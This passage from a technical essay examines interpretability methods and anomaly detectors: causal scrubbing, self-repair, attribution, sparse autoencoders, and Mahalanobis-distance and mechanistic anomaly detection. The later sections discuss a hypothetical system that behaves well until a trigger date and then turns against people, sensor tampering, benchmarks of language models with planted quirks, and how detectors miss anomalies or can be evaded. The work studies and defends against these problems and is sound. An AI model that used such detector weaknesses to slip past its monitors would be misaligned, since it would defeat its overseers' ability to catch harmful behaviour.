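Removing a correlation can also make a wrong hypothesis look better. Suppose two noise terms each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum has variance 3.8, but if scrubbing draws them from different inputs, the sum's variance falls to 2. The scrubbed network then has less noise than the real one. Redwood Research gives this as a reason a hypothesis can pass the test while leaving out something important. With a correlation of −0.9, the variance would rise from 0.2 to 2 and the hypothesis would look worse, so the direction of the error depends on the sign of the correlation.

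The effect could even depend on how we divide the network into parts. If we split one noise term of variance 1 into ten equal parts and sample each from a different input, the variance of their sum falls to 0.1. To avoid this, Redwood Research samples all the unimportant inputs to a component from the same random input, which preserves the correlations among them. As a more general remedy, it proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and accepting the hypothesis only if no addition changes the score much.

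### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because removing it changes the outputs of other components. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score, or logit, for every possible next token. We can calculate a component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. If removing the component didn't change the outputs of later components, it would lower that logit by exactly the direct effect.

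In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct effect on the logit with the effect of ablating that layer, using a 7-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained to cope with missing parts. They expected ablation to lower the logit by at least as much as the direct effect, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it lowered the logit by less. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, and later MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less.

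Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text after removing individual attention heads. They define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

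Part of the repair happens even if no later component changes its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a number proportional to its size, a step called LayerNorm. When a head's output is aligned with the other components' outputs, removing it shrinks the total, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. This adds 0.3 to the logit, which would repair more than half of the damage from losing a head with a direct effect of 0.5.

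This repair comes from correlation. Suppose the total is the sum of ten components, each with variance 1. If they are independent, resampling one of them leaves the variance of the total at 10. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, resampling one lowers the variance from 37 to 31.6, so the typical size of the total falls by a factor of 1.08. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small model on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

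The measured sizes of self-repair are rough, and they come from different models:

| Source of the repair | Size | Where |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Around 30% of a head's direct effect | Average over many layers of several models, on the tokens where each head matters most |
| The single neuron that repairs most | At least 10% of one head's direct effect, in over 40% of cases | Last layer of Llama-7B |
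| Two heads that suppress copying | 39% of all the self-repair | GPT-2 small on the IOI task, after removal of the three main heads |

The last row comes from *Copy Suppression* (2023). The two heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. When those earlier heads are removed, the two heads have less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda illustrate the general pattern with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x.

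They add that if some earlier component drives both, with no link between the two, this doesn't count as the same mechanism. In the example with P and N, suppose N responds to P, so that apart from the means N = −0.9P + W, where W is independent noise. Replacing P with its mean then changes N as well, and the average squared change in the sum is only 0.01. If a common cause drives both instead, N doesn't change, and the average squared change is 1. The correlation is −0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't predict the effect of an ablation.

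Rushing and Nanda think most circuits remain valid despite this problem, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that underestimating their importance does little harm. Findings about borderline components are less reliable. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which distorts LayerNorm most, or holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed during the experiment.

### Credit for an input that the function ignores

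Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The best known method uses Shapley values, from game theory. We reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over all orders. To calculate the expected output when only some inputs are known, we need a distribution for the others. *Marginal* Shapley values draw the unknown inputs from their usual distribution, as if they were independent of the known ones. *Conditional* Shapley values account for the correlations between known and unknown inputs.

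Suppose f = X₁, and X₁ and X₂ are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The function ignores X₂. The expected output is:

| Inputs revealed | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ only | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ only | 0 | 0.9X₂ |
| Both | X₁ | X₁ |

In the marginal version, X₂ never changes the expected output, so it gets no credit. In the conditional version, X₂ changes the expected output by 0.9X₂ if we reveal it first and by 0 if we reveal it second, so it gets the average, 0.45X₂. X₁ gets the rest, X₁ − 0.45X₂. If X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 2, then X₂ gets 0.9 of the credit and X₁ gets 0.1.

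Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treating attribution as a causal question about the function. Setting X₂ to a new value does not change the value of X₁ that the function receives, so crediting X₂ confuses a correlation in the world with an influence on the output.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) object in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that drawing each input independently produces combinations that rarely occur. The explanation then depends on how the function behaves where nobody has trained or tested it. They propose several ways to estimate the conditional distribution, including a Gaussian and a Gaussian copula.

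If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, then X₁, X₂ and 10X₁ − 9X₂ give the same output on every input that actually occurs. Marginal values give X₁ all the credit for the first, none for the second and ten times the output for the third. Conditional values split the credit equally between X₁ and X₂ in all three cases. Marginal values describe the formula, which is usually what we want to understand when we have a network's weights. Conditional values describe which inputs are informative about the output, so someone who wants to know what a monitor could learn from a unit needs them.

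Conditional values also require the unmeasured correlation. In the running example, X and Z each have a correlation of 0.9 with Y, and the correlation r between X and Z is unmeasured. If an output equals X and we divide the credit between X and Z, Z's share is r/2 times the value of Z. The multiplier r/2 is 0 under zero-filling and 0.405 under maximum entropy, and its feasible range is 0.31 to 0.5.

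### Sparse autoencoders and correlated features

Sparse autoencoder training penalizes the number of active features or their total size. This penalty can favor the wrong dictionary when features are correlated, even though the method doesn't assume that they are independent.

Suppose a model represents "begins with s" by a direction a and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction b, both of length 1. On the word "short" the activation is a + b. A dictionary with separate features for a and b uses both, for a total activation of 2. A dictionary with a feature that points along a + b uses only that one, for a total of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total activation, so it favours a "begins with s" feature that does not activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) reports many such gaps in autoencoders for real language models and calls the problem absorption.

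Absorption can also hide the correlation that caused it. If 10% of words begin with s and 1% are "short", the true features have a correlation of 0.30. The learned features are never active together, but their correlation is only −0.03, so they would nearly pass a test for independence.

A related problem arises when the dictionary is too small. Suppose two features, with directions a and b, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and the autoencoder can track only the first. The reconstruction is most accurate if the learned direction is a + 0.9b, which includes most of the second feature. If the features were independent, the best direction would be a alone. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this kind of merging. PolySAE, the 2026 extension that adds terms for pairs and triples of features, still has to learn those features from correlated data.

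Researchers also often assume that the autoencoder's reconstruction error is noise unrelated to the rest of the network. In a layer with 1,000 units, a random error of length 1 has a component of only about 0.03 along any particular direction, so it should barely affect a later unit that responds to only that direction. A systematic error could lie entirely along that direction and affect the unit much more. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 with their reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random errors of the same size. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions considerably more. The errors therefore contain something the network uses, and a circuit made only of learned features omits it.

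### Charging for coincidences

All of these methods let an explanation ignore correlations for free. Surprise accounting, a proposal from ARC, puts a price on them in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the choices that had to come out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if everything unexplained were random.

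ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs 1 for all 256 possible inputs, and the task is to explain why.

| What we have noticed | Bits for the explanation | Estimated chance of a 1 | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
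| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 0.78 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The 0.75 in the second row comes from assuming that the two halves are independent. The pattern of NOT gates implies a correlation of −0.125 between them, which hardly justifies the 15 extra bits. The last observation is that one half is always the opposite of the other, so one of them must be 1. This adds only 7 bits and removes all the remaining surprise.

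The same calculation applies to P and N if they are Gaussian. Ignoring a correlation of −0.9 adds about 1.2 bits per input, while stating the correlation to two decimal places adds about 8 bits once. After seven inputs, stating the correlation takes fewer bits than ignoring it. An explanation that treats P and N as separate modules would therefore need more bits than one that describes how they cancel.

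Surprise accounting also gives a rough idea of when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built one half of the circuit at random and made the other half its opposite, so there was no further structure to find. In general, if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one. Nobody yet knows how to calculate either number reliably for a trained network.

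### Which way does each default push?

The presumption of independence makes a network look more modular than it is, as if each component had its own job and a separate effect. ARC gives the example of a neuron in an image model that detects curves and passes its result to a later curve detector. Researchers assume that no other neuron cancels the signal on the way, because nobody has found one. N does cancel P's signal in this way, so someone who studied only P would badly overestimate how much of its signal gets through.

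Maximum entropy corrects for the correlations we know, but it hides mechanisms that involve three or more variables. In the earlier XOR example, where coins A and B determine C, it treats all three as unrelated. An ablation reveals the mistake, since resampling A changes C half the time. Causal scrubbing avoids the problem in a similar way, by using maximum entropy as a test rather than a description, so performance falls when a mechanism is missing.

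With no default, many claims remain undecided. Suppose a unit adds X and Z, and we have replaced each of them separately with its mean. Each replacement caused an average squared change of 1. The change from replacing both would be 2 + 2r:

| Measured correlations with Y | Presumption of independence | Maximum entropy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 (not feasible) | 3.62 | 3.24 to 4 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.18 | 0.36 to 4 |

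In the first row, we can conclude from the worst case that X and Z matter more together than their separate effects suggest. In the second row, we can't tell from the worst case whether they reinforce or cancel each other. Most pairs of units in a wide layer are more like the second row.

Replacing X and Z together would settle the matter in one experiment, but a circuit with 1,000 connections has about 500,000 pairs to check.

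## How does each default bias anomaly detection?

An anomaly detector compares a network's activations on a new input with its activations on trusted inputs, and flags the new input if the difference is large. It can err by flagging a normal input (a false alarm) or passing an abnormal one (a miss). A wrong assumption about an unmeasured correlation can cause both errors.

### Mahalanobis distance

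A common score for this purpose is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean in units set by the covariance matrix. If the trusted activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance of a new point x is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With one activation, this squared distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With more, it also depends on whether the activations deviate together in their usual way. Suppose two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) has a squared distance of 4.2, but (2, −2) has a squared distance of 80, because the two activations hardly ever deviate this far in opposite directions.

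Σ⁻¹ depends on every cell of the covariance matrix, so one empty cell is enough to leave the distance undefined. In the running example with correlations of 0.6, let all the means be 0 and write the unmeasured correlation between X and Z as

r = 0.36 + 0.64s

where s is the correlation between the parts of X and Z that Y doesn't predict. The point (2, 0, −2) then has a squared distance of 12.5/(1 − s), and (2, 0, 2) has 12.5/(1 + s).

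| Assumption | r | (2, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling | 0 | 8 | 28.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.36 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Worst case | −0.28 to 1 | 6.25 upward, without limit | 6.25 upward, without limit |

If the three activations are jointly Gaussian and the covariance matrix is right, 5% of normal inputs have a squared distance above 7.81 and 1% have one above 11.34. With the 1% threshold, zero-filling flags only (2, 0, 2), while maximum entropy flags both points. The point (2, 0, 2) looks strange under zero-filling because an r of 0 implies that X and Z tend to move in opposite directions once Y is known. If the true r is close to 1, zero-filling flags the wrong point, because (2, 0, −2) is practically impossible, while about one normal input in ten is at least as far out as (2, 0, 2).

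With measured correlations of 0.9, the zero-filled table isn't feasible, and squared distances can be negative. The point (1, 0, 1) gets a squared distance of −3.2, so a detector would rank it as more normal than the mean, which has a distance of 0.

A detector that assumes the worst case about r could use one of two rules. The cautious rule flags an input if any feasible r puts it above the threshold. But unless X and Z are both exactly what Y predicts, some feasible r makes the distance as large as we like, so this rule flags almost every input. The opposite rule flags an input only if every feasible r puts it above the threshold. The smallest feasible squared distance is the larger of the squared distances computed from X and Y alone and from Y and Z alone, so this rule checks only the pairs we measured. For Gaussian activations and the 1% threshold, its false-alarm rate is at most 0.7%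 whatever r is. But it passes the input (2, 0, −2) even if X and Z were equal on every trusted input.

### A correct average and a wrong false-alarm rate

The average squared distance of normal inputs is tr(KΣ), where K is the detector's precision matrix and Σ is the true covariance matrix. If K comes from the maximum-entropy completion, the average is exactly 3 for any r, as in the worst-case argument for maximum entropy. Under zero-filling, K's entry for the unmeasured pair is 1.29 and counts twice in the trace, so the average is 3 + 2.57r.

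For Gaussian activations and a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the results are:

| True r | Average, zero-filling | False alarms, zero-filling | Average, maximum entropy | False alarms, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 2.28 | 0.7% | 3 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 3 | 1% | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.36 | 3.93 | 4.6% | 3 | 1% |
| 1 | 5.57 | 14% | 3 | 2.7% |

Maximum entropy gives the correct average score in every row, but the correct false-alarm rate in only one. The score, a squared distance, is a weighted sum of three squared standard Gaussians, with weights 1, 1 + s and 1 − s. The weights always add up to 3, so the average score is always 3. But when s isn't zero, one weight is larger than the others and the score varies more, so more normal inputs exceed a high threshold.

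The share of normal inputs that exceed the 1% threshold also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the average squared distance is 3, that share can be at most 3/11.34, or 26%, and some distributions reach this limit. Under maximum entropy, the 26% limit holds for any r, whether or not the activations are Gaussian. Under zero-filling, the limit rises to 49% if r is 1. Tail dependence, where activations are extreme together more often than in a Gaussian, can raise the share above 1% even if every covariance is correct.

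We can score held-out trusted inputs and set the threshold at the value that 1% of them exceed, instead of relying on the Gaussian thresholds. This corrects the false-alarm rate under either default, but not the misses. If r is 1, the threshold becomes about 31.5 under zero-filling and 14.8 under maximum entropy. The impossible point (2, 0, −2) scores 8 and 12.5 respectively, so it now passes under both.

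Scoring an input also requires the values of X and Z on that input, so anyone with a few hundred trusted inputs could measure r and wouldn't need a default. For detectors on real networks, the usual difficulty is having too few trusted inputs to estimate thousands or millions of covariances accurately.

### When does ignoring correlations help?

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) studies this problem for classification, where the task is to decide which of two Gaussian groups a point belongs to. Fisher's rule, like the Mahalanobis distance, uses the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. The independence rule, also called naive Bayes, keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero, including those we have measured. The paper proves that under broad conditions the independence rule greatly outperforms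 Fisher's rule when the number of variables grows faster than the number of observations.

Inverting a covariance matrix magnifies the errors in its smallest variances. Sixty examples of 768 activations vary in at most 59 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 709 others. Dividing by zero would put almost any new input infinitely far away. The usual workaround, a pseudoinverse, ignores those directions. Even with 1,500 Gaussian examples, the average squared distance of a new normal input is about twice what it should be. If we estimate only the variances, that average is just 3% too high with 60 examples.

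Ignoring correlations that we know accurately can greatly increase classification error. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an example in which it raises the error rate from 6.7% to 30.9%. Two activations with a correlation of 0.943 reproduce these figures if only the first differs in mean between the groups, by one standard deviation. The independence rule, which ignores the correlation, uses only the first activation and misclassifies 30.9% of inputs. The second activation predicts most of the random variation in the first. Subtracting that prediction removes eight ninths of the first activation's variance and reduces the error to 6.7%.

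The independence rule can also fail when there is too little data. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) shows that errors in thousands of estimated means can add up until the rule is no better than guessing, even when the two groups are perfectly separable.

Shrinkage is a compromise between keeping and discarding the correlations. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, replace the estimated matrix S with

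(1 − α)S + αvI

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and a formula sets α from the data. This pulls every covariance towards zero and every variance towards the average. If all the variances are 1 and α is 0.1, a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.54. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) describes a similar family of classifiers that has Fisher's rule at one end and a form of the independence rule at the other. Shrinkage is a partial presumption of independence that weakens as the data improve. It can't fill an empty cell, because there is no estimate to shrink.

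*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) compared these choices on a language model with 768 activations in its last layer. The detector had to flag chatbot requests that were outside the kinds in its training data. Its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

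| Dataset | Training examples | All covariances | Variances only | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, all classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

Setting every covariance to zero improved detection a lot with 60 examples or fewer, but made it slightly worse with 1,500. To check that the covariance estimate was the problem with small samples, Talur and colleagues kept a model trained on 60 examples but calculated its covariances from about 30,000. The AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.99, so the correlations were very useful once there was enough data to estimate them.

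### Detectors on larger networks

Lee and colleagues introduced the standard version of this detector for neural networks in 2018. It models each class of image as a Gaussian with its own mean but a shared covariance matrix, and scores a new image by its distance from the nearest mean. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested it on 44 image models, setting each threshold so that 95% of normal images passed. On average, 42.5% of images from five unfamiliar datasets also passed.

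The training set had over a million images, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the detector's poor results. In several models where it did badly, the activations had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the activation vectors varied far more in length than Gaussian vectors would. Inputs with short vectors tended to pass whether or not they were normal. Single-colour images often escaped detection because they produce small activations. Under maximum entropy, for instance, halving (2, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 1) cuts its squared distance from 12.5 to 3.1. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before calculating the distances lowered the average miss rate to 34.9%.

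Researchers disagree about what to do with directions in which trusted activations hardly vary. According to *ReMaD* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance magnifies noise in these directions, so the paper's method discards them. This is sensible if they contain only noise. But if X and Z each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their difference has a variance of only 0.02, and a detector that ignores this difference can't detect when X and Z diverge.

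A detector can also ignore correlations between layers. *TrustMix* (2026) calculates a distance at each of several layers and averages them, which gave a better signal in deep networks than the last layer alone. The average ranks inputs exactly as a single distance over all those layers would if every covariance between layers were zero. It catches an input that looks strange in any of those layers, but it can miss one that looks normal in each layer and has an unusual combination of activations across them.

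In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) compared ways of inverting the covariance matrix in a classifier for harmful prompts to language models. Unlike an anomaly detector, the classifier learns from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 activations per layer, the score was 61.3 for the unmodified inverse, 85.2 with variances only and 86.3 with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage. Compared with using variances alone, including correlations with shrinkage raised the score by about one point, while including them without any correction lowered it by about 24. Mohammad and Bayazıt warn that someone who knows the classifier's learned directions might be able to evade it, and any fixed default gives a similar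 opportunity to anyone who knows it.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An unusual activation pattern isn't necessarily a problem, and a bad output can come from activations that look ordinary one layer at a time. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead asks whether the network's output on a new input has the same reason as its outputs on trusted inputs. The Alignment Research Center describes a procedure based on heuristic estimators, which guess a quantity from a set of arguments:

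1. Find arguments that explain why the network's loss, its error as training measures it, is low on average over the trusted inputs.
2. When the loss is also low on a new input, estimate that loss from the same arguments. Presume independence wherever they don't mention a relation.
3. Flag the input if the estimate is high, because the arguments don't explain why the network did well on it.

For example, suppose a network guards a valuable object, and its loss is low when three sensors all report that the object is there. On trusted inputs the object is there 90% of the time, and each sensor is wrong 1% of the time. If we treat the sensors as independent, we estimate that all three report the object 71% of the time, but they actually do so 87% of the time. The explanation is that they respond to the same object and otherwise make independent errors. Now suppose that on a new input the network's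 activations represent the object as gone, yet all three sensors report it. Under this explanation, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million, so we flag the input because somebody may have tampered with the sensors.

The Mahalanobis distance is a crude version of this. If the explanation lists only means and covariances, and we model the activations as Gaussian, the log loss on a new input rises with its squared Mahalanobis distance. But this method treats the activations as a list of numbers and ignores how the network computes one from another.

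### Explanations that cover too little or too much

An incomplete explanation causes false alarms. If fog makes all three sensors wrong at once in 1 of every 1,000 cases where the object is gone, an explanation that leaves out fog will give this a probability a thousand times too low, and we will flag every such input even though nobody has tampered with anything.

Some relations between layers are hard to include in an estimate. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, a later layer computes it again, and the network outputs 1 if the two answers agree. The output is always 1. But if we describe each layer separately and treat the function as a coin flip, we miss that both layers compute the same function, and estimate that the output is 1 only half the time.

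On Filan's podcast AXRP, ARC's Mark Xu discussed a system trained on data up to day 40 that behaves well until day 50 and then turns against people. An explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the check for day 50 has never succeeded. When the check succeeds, the explanation no longer applies, so we can flag the input without knowing what the system is about to do. The same rule would flag a harmless system's first input from 2024 if all its training data came from earlier years.

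Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted inputs, any mechanism used much more often than once in a million inputs has probably appeared already, so flagging everything new should cause about one false alarm per million new inputs. This estimate holds for one rare mechanism but not for many together. If a network has 1,000 harmless mechanisms that are each used once in a million inputs, about 370 will be missing from the trusted set, and together they will cause about 370 false alarms per million.

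An explanation that is too general makes the detector miss anomalies. Suppose we explain the sensor readings by saying that the network chooses actions that make all three sensors report the object. This is true on the trusted inputs, where the network protects the object, but it is equally true when the network tampers with the sensors. Filan similarly objected that a system learning a new board game is reasoning in the same way as before only in a very general sense, and that a description that general could also cover a system that has always been waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

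Trusted data can cover too much in the same way. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a detector that scored 0.326, worse than guessing, when its training data included the class that the supposed anomalies came from. The same detector scored 0.911 after the researchers removed that class from the training data.

### Tests on models with known quirks

Testing these methods requires cases where the network gives a bad output for a known reason. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for measurement tampering. They generated stories, questions about them, and a possibly incorrect measurement of each outcome. A method learns from a trusted set where the measurements are known to be correct, and must then find false measurements elsewhere.

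Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The detector measured the Mahalanobis distance on the combined outputs of simple classifiers at every layer, and was fitted only on easy questions with Alice's name. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of classifier. A variant that subtracted the variances from the covariance matrix scored slightly lower, 0.88 to 0.91.

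This test may have been too easy, because a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated it with 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for faulty ones. The trusted questions used four of the names that called for correct answers, and the test questions used 12 new names of each kind. With one exception, detection was no better than before, and on many tasks it was much worse.

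| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the estimated effects of ablating attention heads | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, variances only | – | 0.729 |
| Number of autoencoder features never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |

The diagonal version of the distance did almost as well as the full one, but it used different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring correlations. Ablation-based scores come closer to measuring the network's mechanism, but they weren't clearly better.

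The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, the average score across all detectors was 0.89 or higher for every kind of arithmetic, but only 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging whether a review was positive. On both of those tasks, the model had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was a difference to detect.

Combining detectors may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between Mahalanobis distance scores and scores from a method that compares each input with its nearest trusted neighbours. The two detectors would probably fail on the same tasks, so multiplying their miss rates would make the pair look much safer than it is. A detector based on ablation effects was less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding those effects to the activations didn't improve detection.
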